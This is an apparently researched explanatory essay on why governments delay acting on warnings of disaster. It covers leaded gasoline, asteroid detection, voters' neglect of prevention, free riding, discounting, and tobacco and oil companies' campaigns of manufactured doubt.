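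The best-known estimate of the total harm comes from McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022). They combined census data with blood tests, and used leaded gasoline consumption to estimate children's blood lead for the years before national testing began. They counted anyone above 5 micrograms per deciliter, the official threshold for concern at the time, as the Los Angeles Times explains in *Half of U.S. adults were exposed to harmful lead levels as kids* (2022). More than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had exceeded that level in early childhood. Using published estimates of how lead affects intelligence, the researchers calculated a total loss of 824 million IQ points, or about 2.6 per person in the country. People born between 1951 and 1980 bore most of the loss.

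The nine-digit total is much less certain than it looks, because it relies on estimated exposures for people who were never tested. It also includes harm from lead in paint and pipes, so gasoline caused only part of it. But even half the total would be an enormous loss, and people who suffer this damage as children do not recover from it.

Many poorer countries kept using leaded gasoline for decades after richer ones had stopped. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) counts 117 countries that still used it in 2002, when the agency began a campaign that helped them upgrade refineries and test people's blood. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped in 2006, and Algeria, the last country, stopped in July 2021. UNEP estimates that ending its use avoids more than 1.2 million early deaths each year and saves $2.45 trillion, though part of that sum assumes that less lead means less crime, which researchers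 still dispute. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### Does a warning heeded after half a century count as used?

Lead does its worst damage in early childhood, so whether the government acted in time on leaded gasoline depends on when a person was born. It acted too late for nearly all Americans born before the 1970s, but in time for those born since the late 1980s. The warning period was therefore "partly used", though that label makes the record sound better than it was. In 1925 hardly any cars ran on leaded gasoline, sales had stopped, and General Motors' own researchers had tested alcohol as another way to prevent knocking. A ban then would have taken away one young business's product, whereas by 1973 the government had to change the whole country's fuel supply.

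Nobody had good evidence that leaded gasoline harmed the public until Patterson's work in 1965, largely because the government had left the research to the companies that sold lead. The Surgeon General's committee had asked for exactly the studies that could have tested Henderson's prediction. If Henderson's warning is treated as a guess and the count starts in 1965, the United States took 8 years to issue its first limits and 21 to remove most of the lead, about as long as the world took to bring in adequate controls on CFCs. Many of the worst-affected children were born after 1965, while the government was still deciding what to do.

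### Asteroids

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, the geologist Walter Alvarez and two colleagues reported that rocks from the time when the dinosaurs died out contain a thin layer rich in iridium, a metal rare on Earth but common in asteroids. They argued that an asteroid about ten kilometers across had caused the extinction. Even an asteroid one kilometer wide could end civilization by throwing up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. One that size hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years.

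Scientists proposed a systematic search for near-Earth asteroids in 1992, and NASA did little about it at first. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet crash into Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Congress asked for a plan soon afterward. In 1998 NASA committed itself to finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometer within ten years. It met the goal by 2011, slightly late. The search removed most of the risk without anyone having to deflect an asteroid, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path for decades ahead once they find it, and none of the large ones they have found will hit the Earth in the next century.

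Few warnings could be easier to act on than the one about asteroids. NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search as late as 2009. No company profited from the danger, so nobody paid scientists to question it. The United States could do nearly all the work itself and would have benefited even if no other country helped. Anyone with a good telescope could check the results. Governments also had plenty of time, because the chance of a large impact during the 31 years between the Alvarez paper and the end of the search was less than one in 10,000. An equally slow response to a growing threat would have been disastrous.

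Even with these advantages, the United States missed its next goal. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 meters by the end of 2020. An asteroid that size could destroy a large city or a small country, and one hits about every 20,000 years. Congress did not provide enough money for the telescopes, and astronomers have still found only about 45 percent of an estimated 25,000. Nobody opposed the search, but few voters or companies pressed for it, so other space projects kept getting funded first.

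NASA has shown that it can move an asteroid. On September 26, 2022, it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 meters wide that circles a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds. The crash shortened it by about 33 minutes, largely because debris flying off the surface gave the asteroid an extra push. The mission cost about $325 million. A more solid asteroid might throw off less debris and move less. In 2024, the European Space Agency launched a probe called Hera to examine the effects of the crash up close.

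The method works only with years of notice. DART reached its target a little over five years after NASA approved the preliminary design. In December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide that might hit the Earth in December 2032. In late January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1 percent, which triggered the first formal alert from the UN-endorsed international warning network. The estimate peaked at 3.1 percent in February, the highest astronomers had ever calculated for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week further observations had reduced it almost to zero. If the asteroid had been on course to hit, eight years would probably have been just enough time to respond.

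Astronomers found 2024 YR4 two days after its closest approach to Earth, because it came from the direction of the Sun, where telescopes on the ground cannot see. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, that will search closer to the Sun and detect asteroids by their heat, which makes dark ones easier to find. Its designers proposed it in the mid-2000s. NASA turned it down several times, adopted it in 2019, and then postponed the launch by two years to save money. The telescope will cost about $1.2 billion, and NASA has been aiming to launch it in September 2027. It should find about two-thirds of the asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years and could reach Congress's goal of 90 percent in the late 2030s, almost 20 years after the deadline.

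## Why do voters and governments put off prevention?

Prevention costs money now, while its benefits often come late, are hard to see or go to other people. Governments therefore have a reason to wait even when nobody disputes the danger. For example, Congress told NASA to find smaller asteroids but then did not fund the search. But voters object to prevention less than politicians tend to think, and several of the usual explanations for delay apply only to certain kinds of threat.

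### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from American elections. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that flood-prone counties and bad years for the president's party would not distort the result.

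Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on how people voted.

Yet preparedness was a much better investment than relief. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for defenses wearing out. The total is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The next dollar would also save less than the average one if governments fund the most useful projects first. Even so, the low end is well above the cost. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average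 of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Voters may respond more to a check than to a public good, whether it comes before or after a disaster. This could explain why they seemed myopic to Healy and Malhotra. In one of the pair's tests, only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while money for public work such as clearing debris won none. The data could not settle the question because only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals.

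Later studies from other places have mixed results. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French mayors who adopted prevention plans protected their towns' budgets but gained nothing at the next election. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) finds that a Mexico City program that helped households cope with water shortages won votes for the party that ran it. The families it helped relied less on poor water sources, so they could notice the benefit before the next shortage. California stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* finds that this had no overall effect on support for incumbents, with modest gains only in places where there had been little earlier disruption to insurance.

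Relief doesn't always win votes either. Germany's governing Social Democrats gained about seven percentage points in the areas they helped after the Elbe flood of 2002. But the US government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. News coverage had focused on the botched rescue. *Money Isn't Everything*, a study of Brazil, argues that voters are unlikely to reward relief when they are unsure who is responsible for dealing with disasters.

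### Do voters dislike prevention, or not hear about it?

Election results show only what voters rewarded. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 what they wanted. When they had to choose between prevention and relief, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

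The researchers then described a governor running for re-election who had either declined to raise disaster spending or raised it and paid for the increase with higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

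Answers about an imaginary governor commit respondents to nothing, and the sample was not random, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures on disaster preparedness on general election ballots. Voters passed 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven is a small number, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster, but the results make it hard to argue that voters refuse to pay for prevention.

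Both sets of results make sense if most voters never learn what their government has spent on prevention. They learn about it when a survey question or ballot paper describes it, but not from a presidential election, whereas they see relief on television. Politicians also seem to misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about relief, which gives them little reason to publicize prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is bipartisan and not wasteful, and if officials explain what it is for.

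### Free riding between countries

Emissions cuts have a further problem, because most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose two countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $6 billion, and each country's cut prevents $4 billion of damage at home and $4 billion in the other country. The table shows each country's gain or loss in billions of dollars.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
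| **A cuts** | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| **A does not cut** | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

Countries A and B are each $2 billion better off if they don't cut emissions, whatever the other does. So neither cuts, although both would gain if both did. Each hopes to benefit from the other's cuts without paying for its own, which economists call free riding. The problem gets worse with more countries. A country that would suffer 2 percent of the world's climate damage pays the full cost of its own cuts and keeps about 2 percent of the benefit.

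Whether a country gains by acting alone depends on the costs and benefits. If a cut cost $3 billion, each country would gain. By the EPA's estimates, the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country did.

Free riding is also a much smaller obstacle within a country. A country that builds a flood wall keeps nearly all the benefit. Some residents may hope that their neighbors will pay for it, but the government can tax everyone. People can also rely on others' immunity instead of getting vaccinated, but a government can pay for vaccines or require them in schools. No authority can tax countries in the same way, so free riding can still weaken some defenses against pandemics. For example, a country that promptly reports a new virus protects the rest of the world but risks losing trade and tourists.

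Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory game modeled on the Paris Agreement, in which players pledged chips to help avoid a shared catastrophe. Most gave fewer chips than they had promised. A "name-and-shame" review of each player's effort barely raised contributions.

### Winners and losers at home

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews and found little evidence that free riding drives climate policy. They reasoned that if it did, governments would match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty restrained free riders. But Finland began taxing carbon two years before the first climate treaty.

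Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict within countries explains the record better. A carbon price lowers the value of coal mines and power plants, and of their workers' skills. The losers know who they are and have money and votes to resist with, and some companies have also paid to cast doubt on the science. Many of the winners either work in industries that are still small or are too young to vote. Government policy then depends on which side has more power. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after an election changed the government, though other countries' policies had changed little.

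Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, objected that standard models of free riding make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested. They have a point. In the table above, A's best choice is the same whatever B does, so the model gives no reason to expect countries to match each other's cuts. A country would also make any cut that benefits it more than it costs, with or without a treaty. The model does predict that countries will cut less than would be best for all of them together, and they have cut less than that.

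Aklin and Mildenberger replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023) that evidence for free-riding is still missing. Some newer findings support them. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that only unconditional pledges by foreign governments raised public support for ambitious policy. People worried mainly about free riders should have responded at least as well to conditional pledges. But the experiments measured public opinion, and governments may calculate differently.

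The two theories are compatible. Free riding can explain why the world as a whole does too little, but domestic conflict explains much better why Australia reversed itself within two years and why some countries acted decades before others.

### Discounting and short terms

Economists usually count a future harm as less than the same harm today, because money invested now would grow and because many people care less about later years. With a yearly discount rate *r*, a harm *H* that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of *H*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. A harm of 100 in 50 years has a present value of about 61 at a rate of 1 percent and about 9 at 5 percent. A government that uses the 1 percent rate would therefore spend 50 now to prevent that harm, while one that uses 5 percent would refuse to spend 10.

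Economists who accept the same climate science can therefore recommend very different policies. The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned and published in 2006, used a discount rate of about 1.4 percent and called for rapid cuts. William Nordhaus used about 4 percent and favored a slower start.

Discounting does little to explain why people put off preventing harms that are only a few years away. At an annual discount rate of 5 percent, a harm of 100 in five years counts as 78 today. The worst climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear catastrophe within the next several years, according to an essay in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics. People may also discount public dangers less heavily than their own money. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which the tendency to dismiss uncertain future consequences was much weaker for environmental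 policy than for personal finances, or absent altogether.

Politicians have another reason to look only a few years ahead. If the yearly risk of a severe pandemic is 2 percent, a president has about an 8 percent chance of facing one during a four-year term. In the other 92 percent of terms, a president can let the stockpile run down without visible consequences. Voters do not seem to cause this short horizon, at least in the American data. Healy and Malhotra found that preparedness projects started and finished within one term won no more votes than longer ones, and that spending just before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years.

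### Panic and neglect

Disasters can briefly make prevention popular. In January 2005 California's water department publicly warned that the Central Valley's levees were a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64 percent of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with majorities in counties that most of the work would not protect.

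New Orleans has twice gone through the cycle of panic and neglect that health experts described before COVID-19. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began strengthening the city's levees, with completion planned for 1978. It postponed that date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection first. Concern had faded, although the survey questions differed and some repairs had been made by then.

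Most disasters don't even produce the panic. Healy and Malhotra found that federal relief rose with the damage in a county, but preparedness spending did not rise significantly. Attention also doesn't always disappear afterward. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, people still strongly preferred prevention, although support for more prevention spending had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief. Laws can also stay in force after attention fades, as Taiwan's rules on medical reserves did after SARS.

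### When success looks like a false alarm

If prevention works, the disaster doesn't happen, and the people who warned of it seem to have exaggerated. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every American child caught measles, and several hundred died of it each year. Most parents today have never seen a case, so the vaccine's rare side effects can seem more dangerous than the disease.

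Even partial success is easy to miss, because few people can say how much worse a disaster would have been without preparation. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency, FEMA, ran a program called Project Impact, which gave communities grants of up to $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration canceled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck near Seattle. Supporters credited the program with limiting the damage.

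Governments can make prevention more visible, however. Project Impact involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favorable to them in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since those counties may have differed in other ways. Airport security, which every passenger sees, received large sums after September 11, 2001. Success is also easier to see when a harm has already begun, as when blood tests showed lead levels falling.

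### Which warnings should suffer most?

The lack of electoral reward, short terms of office and the invisibility of success should hold back almost any preventive measure, including those against ozone depletion and large asteroids. These obstacles therefore can't explain why governments responded better to those two warnings. They probably make prevention harder to fund, but a measure can still pass if it is cheap or has other supporters.

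Each of the remaining mechanisms applies only to some threats. Discounting would explain why people neglect distant harms, and the cycle of panic and neglect would explain why they neglect rare ones, which they have time to forget. Free riding matters when a country's efforts mainly protect others, and domestic conflict matters when prevention threatens a powerful industry. Climate change involves distant harm, free riding and powerful industries that would lose from prevention, while pandemic preparation is neglected mostly because attention fades between outbreaks.

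## How much delay came from companies that knew the danger and disputed it?

Tobacco and oil companies spent decades disputing dangers that their own scientists had recognized. This is manufactured doubt, an interested party's effort to make settled evidence look unsettled. Nobody has measured how much delay it caused overall. It probably added years to delays that would have been long anyway, because governments also moved slowly on threats that no company disputed.

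### How cigarette companies used science

In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients with other illnesses. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, while 27 of the others were. An American study found a similar pattern the same year, and in 1953 researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumors on the skin of mice. That November a panel advising the British health ministry concluded that the link between smoking and lung cancer was real and probably causal, but the ministry did not publish the panel's report.

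A month later the heads of almost every large American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. One of the firm's memos from that month, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, describes "a serious problem of public relations". The firm's founder, John Hill, persuaded the companies that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Paying for research would make them look responsible and give them scientists to quote, and they could say that nobody knew the answer as long as research continued.

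The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran. On January 4, 1954, they announced it in "A Frank Statement", an advertisement that appeared in more than 400 newspapers. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list of charges the US government later brought, summarizes the advertisement's promises to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and publish the results.

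Some of the research was good science, but much of it dealt with other possible causes of cancer or basic biology. The companies answered each new finding by asking for more proof. In 1961 their trade group, the Tobacco Institute, said that recent research had weakened the case against smoking. In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. According to a newspaper headline in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the institute replied that the report was not the final chapter and called for more research. Almost two years later, the institute still described the matter as an "open question".

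The companies also promoted scientists who disagreed with the majority. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes a federal judge's finding that industry lawyers picked out "friendly" scientific witnesses, paid them enormous fees and often hid the connection. The lawyers told scientists what research they should and should not do.

All this helped the companies resist regulation. In 1966 a lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson urged the industry to fight new rules together by attacking existing studies and assuring officials that more research was under way. Companies also offered voluntary limits on advertising. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a British company shows that the industry knew these limits did not work and promoted them to prevent binding ones.

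The best-known description of the method is in a 1969 Brown & Williamson memo, quoted in Trinity College's *Fake News*. Its unnamed author wrote "Doubt is our product" and explained that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts the public already had in mind, and also a way to establish a controversy. The companies did not have to convince anyone that cigarettes were safe, because the belief that experts disagreed gave smokers an excuse not to quit and politicians an excuse to wait.

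### The 2006 ruling

The US Department of Justice sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* that they had defrauded the public for decades. She found that they had jointly denied the link between smoking and disease since the 1950s, although they acknowledged it in internal documents. She dated the scientific consensus to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. For the first ten years, then, the companies exaggerated doubts that some independent scientists still shared, and after 1964 they had to invent scientific uncertainty.

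The companies argued that they had meant their 1954 promises and kept them. Philip Morris called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

An earlier appeals court decision had stopped Kessler from making the companies give up past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections. After more litigation, the corrections first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*. That was 11 years after the ruling and almost 64 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

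By then the industry had also changed its story. The historian Robert Proctor pointed out in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007) that companies sued by smokers now claimed everyone had always known cigarettes were harmful, so the smokers had only themselves to blame.

### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Oil companies had good forecasts of the harm their product would do. In 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of Exxon's forecasts in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's scientists and found 16 temperature projections from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of these with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues.

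The researchers first compared the projected rate of warming with the rate that thermometers recorded up to 2019, and 10 of the 16 projections matched within the margins of error. But a good climate model can give a wrong forecast if the modeler guesses wrong about future emissions. They therefore also compared warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and 12 of the 16 matched.

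They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast that temperatures will not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of the no-change forecast)

The score measures how much smaller a projection's error is than the error from assuming no change in temperature. If the no-change forecast misses by 0.5°C and the projection misses by 0.1°C, the score is 80 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67 percent, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 percent. The three scenarios that James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent. On average, Exxon's scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade, and the academic and government scientists expected 0.19°C.

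Exxon's scientists therefore knew about as much as other climate scientists, and they published some of what they knew. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were published papers. The deception that Supran and colleagues describe is that the company's leaders made statements that did not match this research.

| Subject | Company scientists' conclusions | Company's public statements |
|---|---|---|
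| Reliability of models | A 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming at a CO2 level of 600 parts per million than at 450 | In 2015 chief executive Rex Tillerson said nobody really knew the difference, because the models were not good enough |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company said uncertainty still limited any measurement of the human role |
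| A coming ice age | A 1977 briefing warned of temperatures above any in at least 150,000 years | In 1997 chief executive Lee Raymond said that some of those warning of warming had predicted an ice age in the 1970s |

A 1988 Exxon memo included a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Climate scientists were uncertain about a good deal at the time, and the IPCC did not conclude that humans had detectably warmed the planet until 1995. But the company's own projections ruled out zero warming from burning fossil fuels, and its executives continued to question the human role until at least 2013.

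### The oil industry's campaigns

In 1989 Exxon and other oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition with their trade groups to oppose limits on emissions. In 1995 the coalition's scientific advisers wrote in a draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied and that the skeptics' alternative theories were unconvincing. The coalition cut the passage on the skeptics from the final version.

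In April 1998, a few months after countries agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a group that included Exxon and Chevron employees drafted a plan at the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association. They proposed to recruit and train scientists who were new to the public debate, and to supply journalists and schools with material about uncertainty. The plan would succeed, they wrote, when ordinary citizens and the media recognized that climate science was uncertain. The New York Times obtained the plan that month, and the institute said it was only a proposal. It is unclear how much of it the companies carried out, but ExxonMobil funded several groups that disputed climate science, and said in 2008 that it would stop funding some of them.

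ExxonMobil denies that it hid what it knew. It says it has contributed openly to climate research and that its critics have quoted its documents selectively. It also objected that earlier work by Supran and Oreskes had mixed up Exxon's research with advertisements by Mobil, a separate company until 1999. That objection is fair for some of the older advertisements, but it does not apply to what Raymond and Tillerson said as heads of the company. ExxonMobil often cites its victory in a 2019 New York trial, in which the judge praised its employees' diligence. That trial concerned whether the company had misled investors about the costs of future climate rules, and the judge stressed that it was not about responsibility for climate change. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against the industry.

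Those lawsuits may soon end. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor over the local costs of climate change. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard the companies' request to block the case, which the Trump administration supports (Thakore and Kim 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*). Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, thought some justices seemed skeptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar suits can proceed (Kusnetz 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The justices are considering whether state courts can hear such claims, so a victory for the companies would not settle whether they deceived anyone.

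### How much delay did the campaigns cause?

The clearest measurement of delay is for second-hand smoke. According to the European Environment Agency, the tobacco industry disputed this danger from the 1970s with the same methods it had used for smoking itself. When the US Environmental Protection Agency began assessing the risk, Philip Morris followed what it called a "sand in the gears" strategy, with help from a Virginia congressman. Landman and Glantz (2009) report that this delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

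Effects on public opinion are harder to measure. In 1954, about 40 percent of Americans told Gallup that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Six years later, with much stronger evidence available, the share was only about 50 percent. By 1969, after the Surgeon General's report, it was about 70 percent. This fits the idea that the companies kept people unsure, but smokers also have their own reasons to doubt that smoking will kill them.

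In a 2017 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised people's estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. Among people who saw both, the effects cancelled out. A message disputing the consensus can therefore undo the effect of an accurate one, at least for a short time. The experiment did not test whether such a message changes votes or laws.

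*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) estimates that lobbying reduced the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of becoming law from 55 percent to 42 percent. The bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Meng and Rode used stock prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose from the bill, then compared this with what each had spent on lobbying. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the losers' spending was more effective.

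A drop of 13 points is large, but even without lobbying, the bill would have had an almost 50% chance of failing. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* lists other common explanations, including the Democrats' loss of the 60-seat Senate majority they needed to overcome a filibuster and President Obama's decision to put health care first. The estimate also covers all lobbying, much of which was about costs and jobs rather than the science.

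The Kyoto Protocol met similar objections. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Business groups then spent about $13 million on advertisements that mostly attacked the treaty as unfair and ineffective. Doubts about the science may have made it easier for senators to reject the treaty, but many of them would have opposed it anyway.

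Other cases also suggest that manufactured doubt explains only part of the delay. Governments let their pandemic stockpiles expire even though no company paid scientists to deny that pandemics happen. Norway's leaders have accepted climate science for decades and still approve new oil fields. Denial also does not always prevent regulation. DuPont disputed the danger of CFCs for more than ten years, but the United States banned them from most spray cans during that time.

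Even after people accept the facts, they may be slow to act on them. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to 25 percent in 1990 and 11 percent in 2023. Nicotine is addictive, and governments took decades to raise taxes, restrict advertising and ban smoking indoors. Britain's Medical Research Council called smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1957, seven years before the Surgeon General's committee did. But Britain did not put health warnings on cigarette packs until 1971, five years after the United States.

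Knowledge does make a difference, however. British doctors, who knew the evidence best, cut down on smoking much faster than other British men in the 1950s and 1960s. This suggests that many more smokers would have quit early if the companies had told the truth. Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that American efforts against smoking had prevented about 8 million early deaths since 1964, so starting a few years sooner could have prevented hundreds of thousands more.

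### When the best-informed party has reason to hide the danger

A company that makes a dangerous product often has the best data about the danger and the most to lose from sharing it. In 1963 Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The next year the Surgeon General's committee, which did not have the industry's research, called smoking a habit. The government did not officially call nicotine addictive until 1988. During those 25 years the industry knew something important that regulators did not. Lead companies also knew important things that regulators did not for much of the period when they controlled the research on leaded gasoline.

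Exxon's case was different because governments already had equally good forecasts from independent scientists. The company could confuse the public but not hide the warning from officials. Independent research therefore limits the harm an industry can do by hiding its own findings, and a company's public confidence in its product is poor evidence of safety.

AI is unusual because the heads of leading companies voice the warning themselves. In 2023, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. AI developers, executives and investors also gave more than $180 million in political donations before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm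 Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules. But unlike the cigarette makers, who were nearly united, AI companies disagree about regulation, as *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) explains.

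## Must scientists reach an official consensus before governments act?

Governments can act without an official scientific consensus, and they may not act even when there is one. They signed the treaty to protect the ozone layer before scientists knew what caused the hole over Antarctica, but let carbon dioxide emissions rise for decades after climate scientists published an agreed assessment. Agreement among scientists still helps because it weakens the excuse that experts are divided, which cigarette and oil companies worked hard to promote, and gives negotiators from rival countries the same numbers to work from. But official bodies can be slow to correct a mistake, as the WHO was about how COVID-19 spreads.

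### How a consensus body works

A consensus body is a standing institution that states what the relevant scientists agree on. The best known is the IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It does no research of its own. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008), the panel publishes an assessment every five to seven years, and thousands of experts take part in each one.

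Governments and scientific organizations nominate authors for IPCC reports, and a bureau of elected scientists chooses among them. The authors review published research and circulate drafts to outside experts and then to governments. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, at least two review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every comment. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. The authors use fixed terms for their certainty, with "likely" meaning a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

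Governments are involved again at the end, when they accept the full report without discussing it line by line (IPCC, 2024). But they must approve every line of the short summary for policymakers, and a single country can hold up a sentence. In 2023, delegates from 195 countries spent a week on one such summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that large emitters and fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message.

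In return, governments find it awkward to dispute a text they have approved, though some still do. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary their delegates had approved two months earlier.

The ozone treaty's scientific panel has a simpler process, because the scientists write and approve their own summary. Their findings go to the treaty's members, who can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote. The members of the climate convention never agreed on voting rules, so they need consensus for almost everything. A warning from the IPCC can therefore be as clear as one from the ozone panel and still not lead to action.

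### Did agreement come before action?

The political scientist Peter Haas made the best-known case for the influence of experts. In a 1992 article, he described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. He argued that officials turn to these specialists when they face a technical problem they don't understand, and that some of the specialists then gain posts in government and change how officials see the government's interests. His main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Governments in the region adopted stronger controls when marine scientists and their allies had gained influence in the ministries, as they had in Algeria and Egypt.

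The history of acid rain fits this theory well. European countries agreed to binding cuts only after a joint program had measured where the sulfur went. In 1994 they set a different target for each country, using a computer model of how much acid each region's soils and lakes could absorb. They could hardly have negotiated such targets without trusting the same data.

A joint scientific assessment also preceded the ozone treaty. About 150 scientists from several countries published it in early 1986, sponsored by NASA, WMO and other agencies. Until then, each side in the negotiations could cite its own country's reports. Edward Parson, the historian of the treaty, gives the assessment much of the credit for shifting the delegates' debate from whether to limit CFCs to how much.

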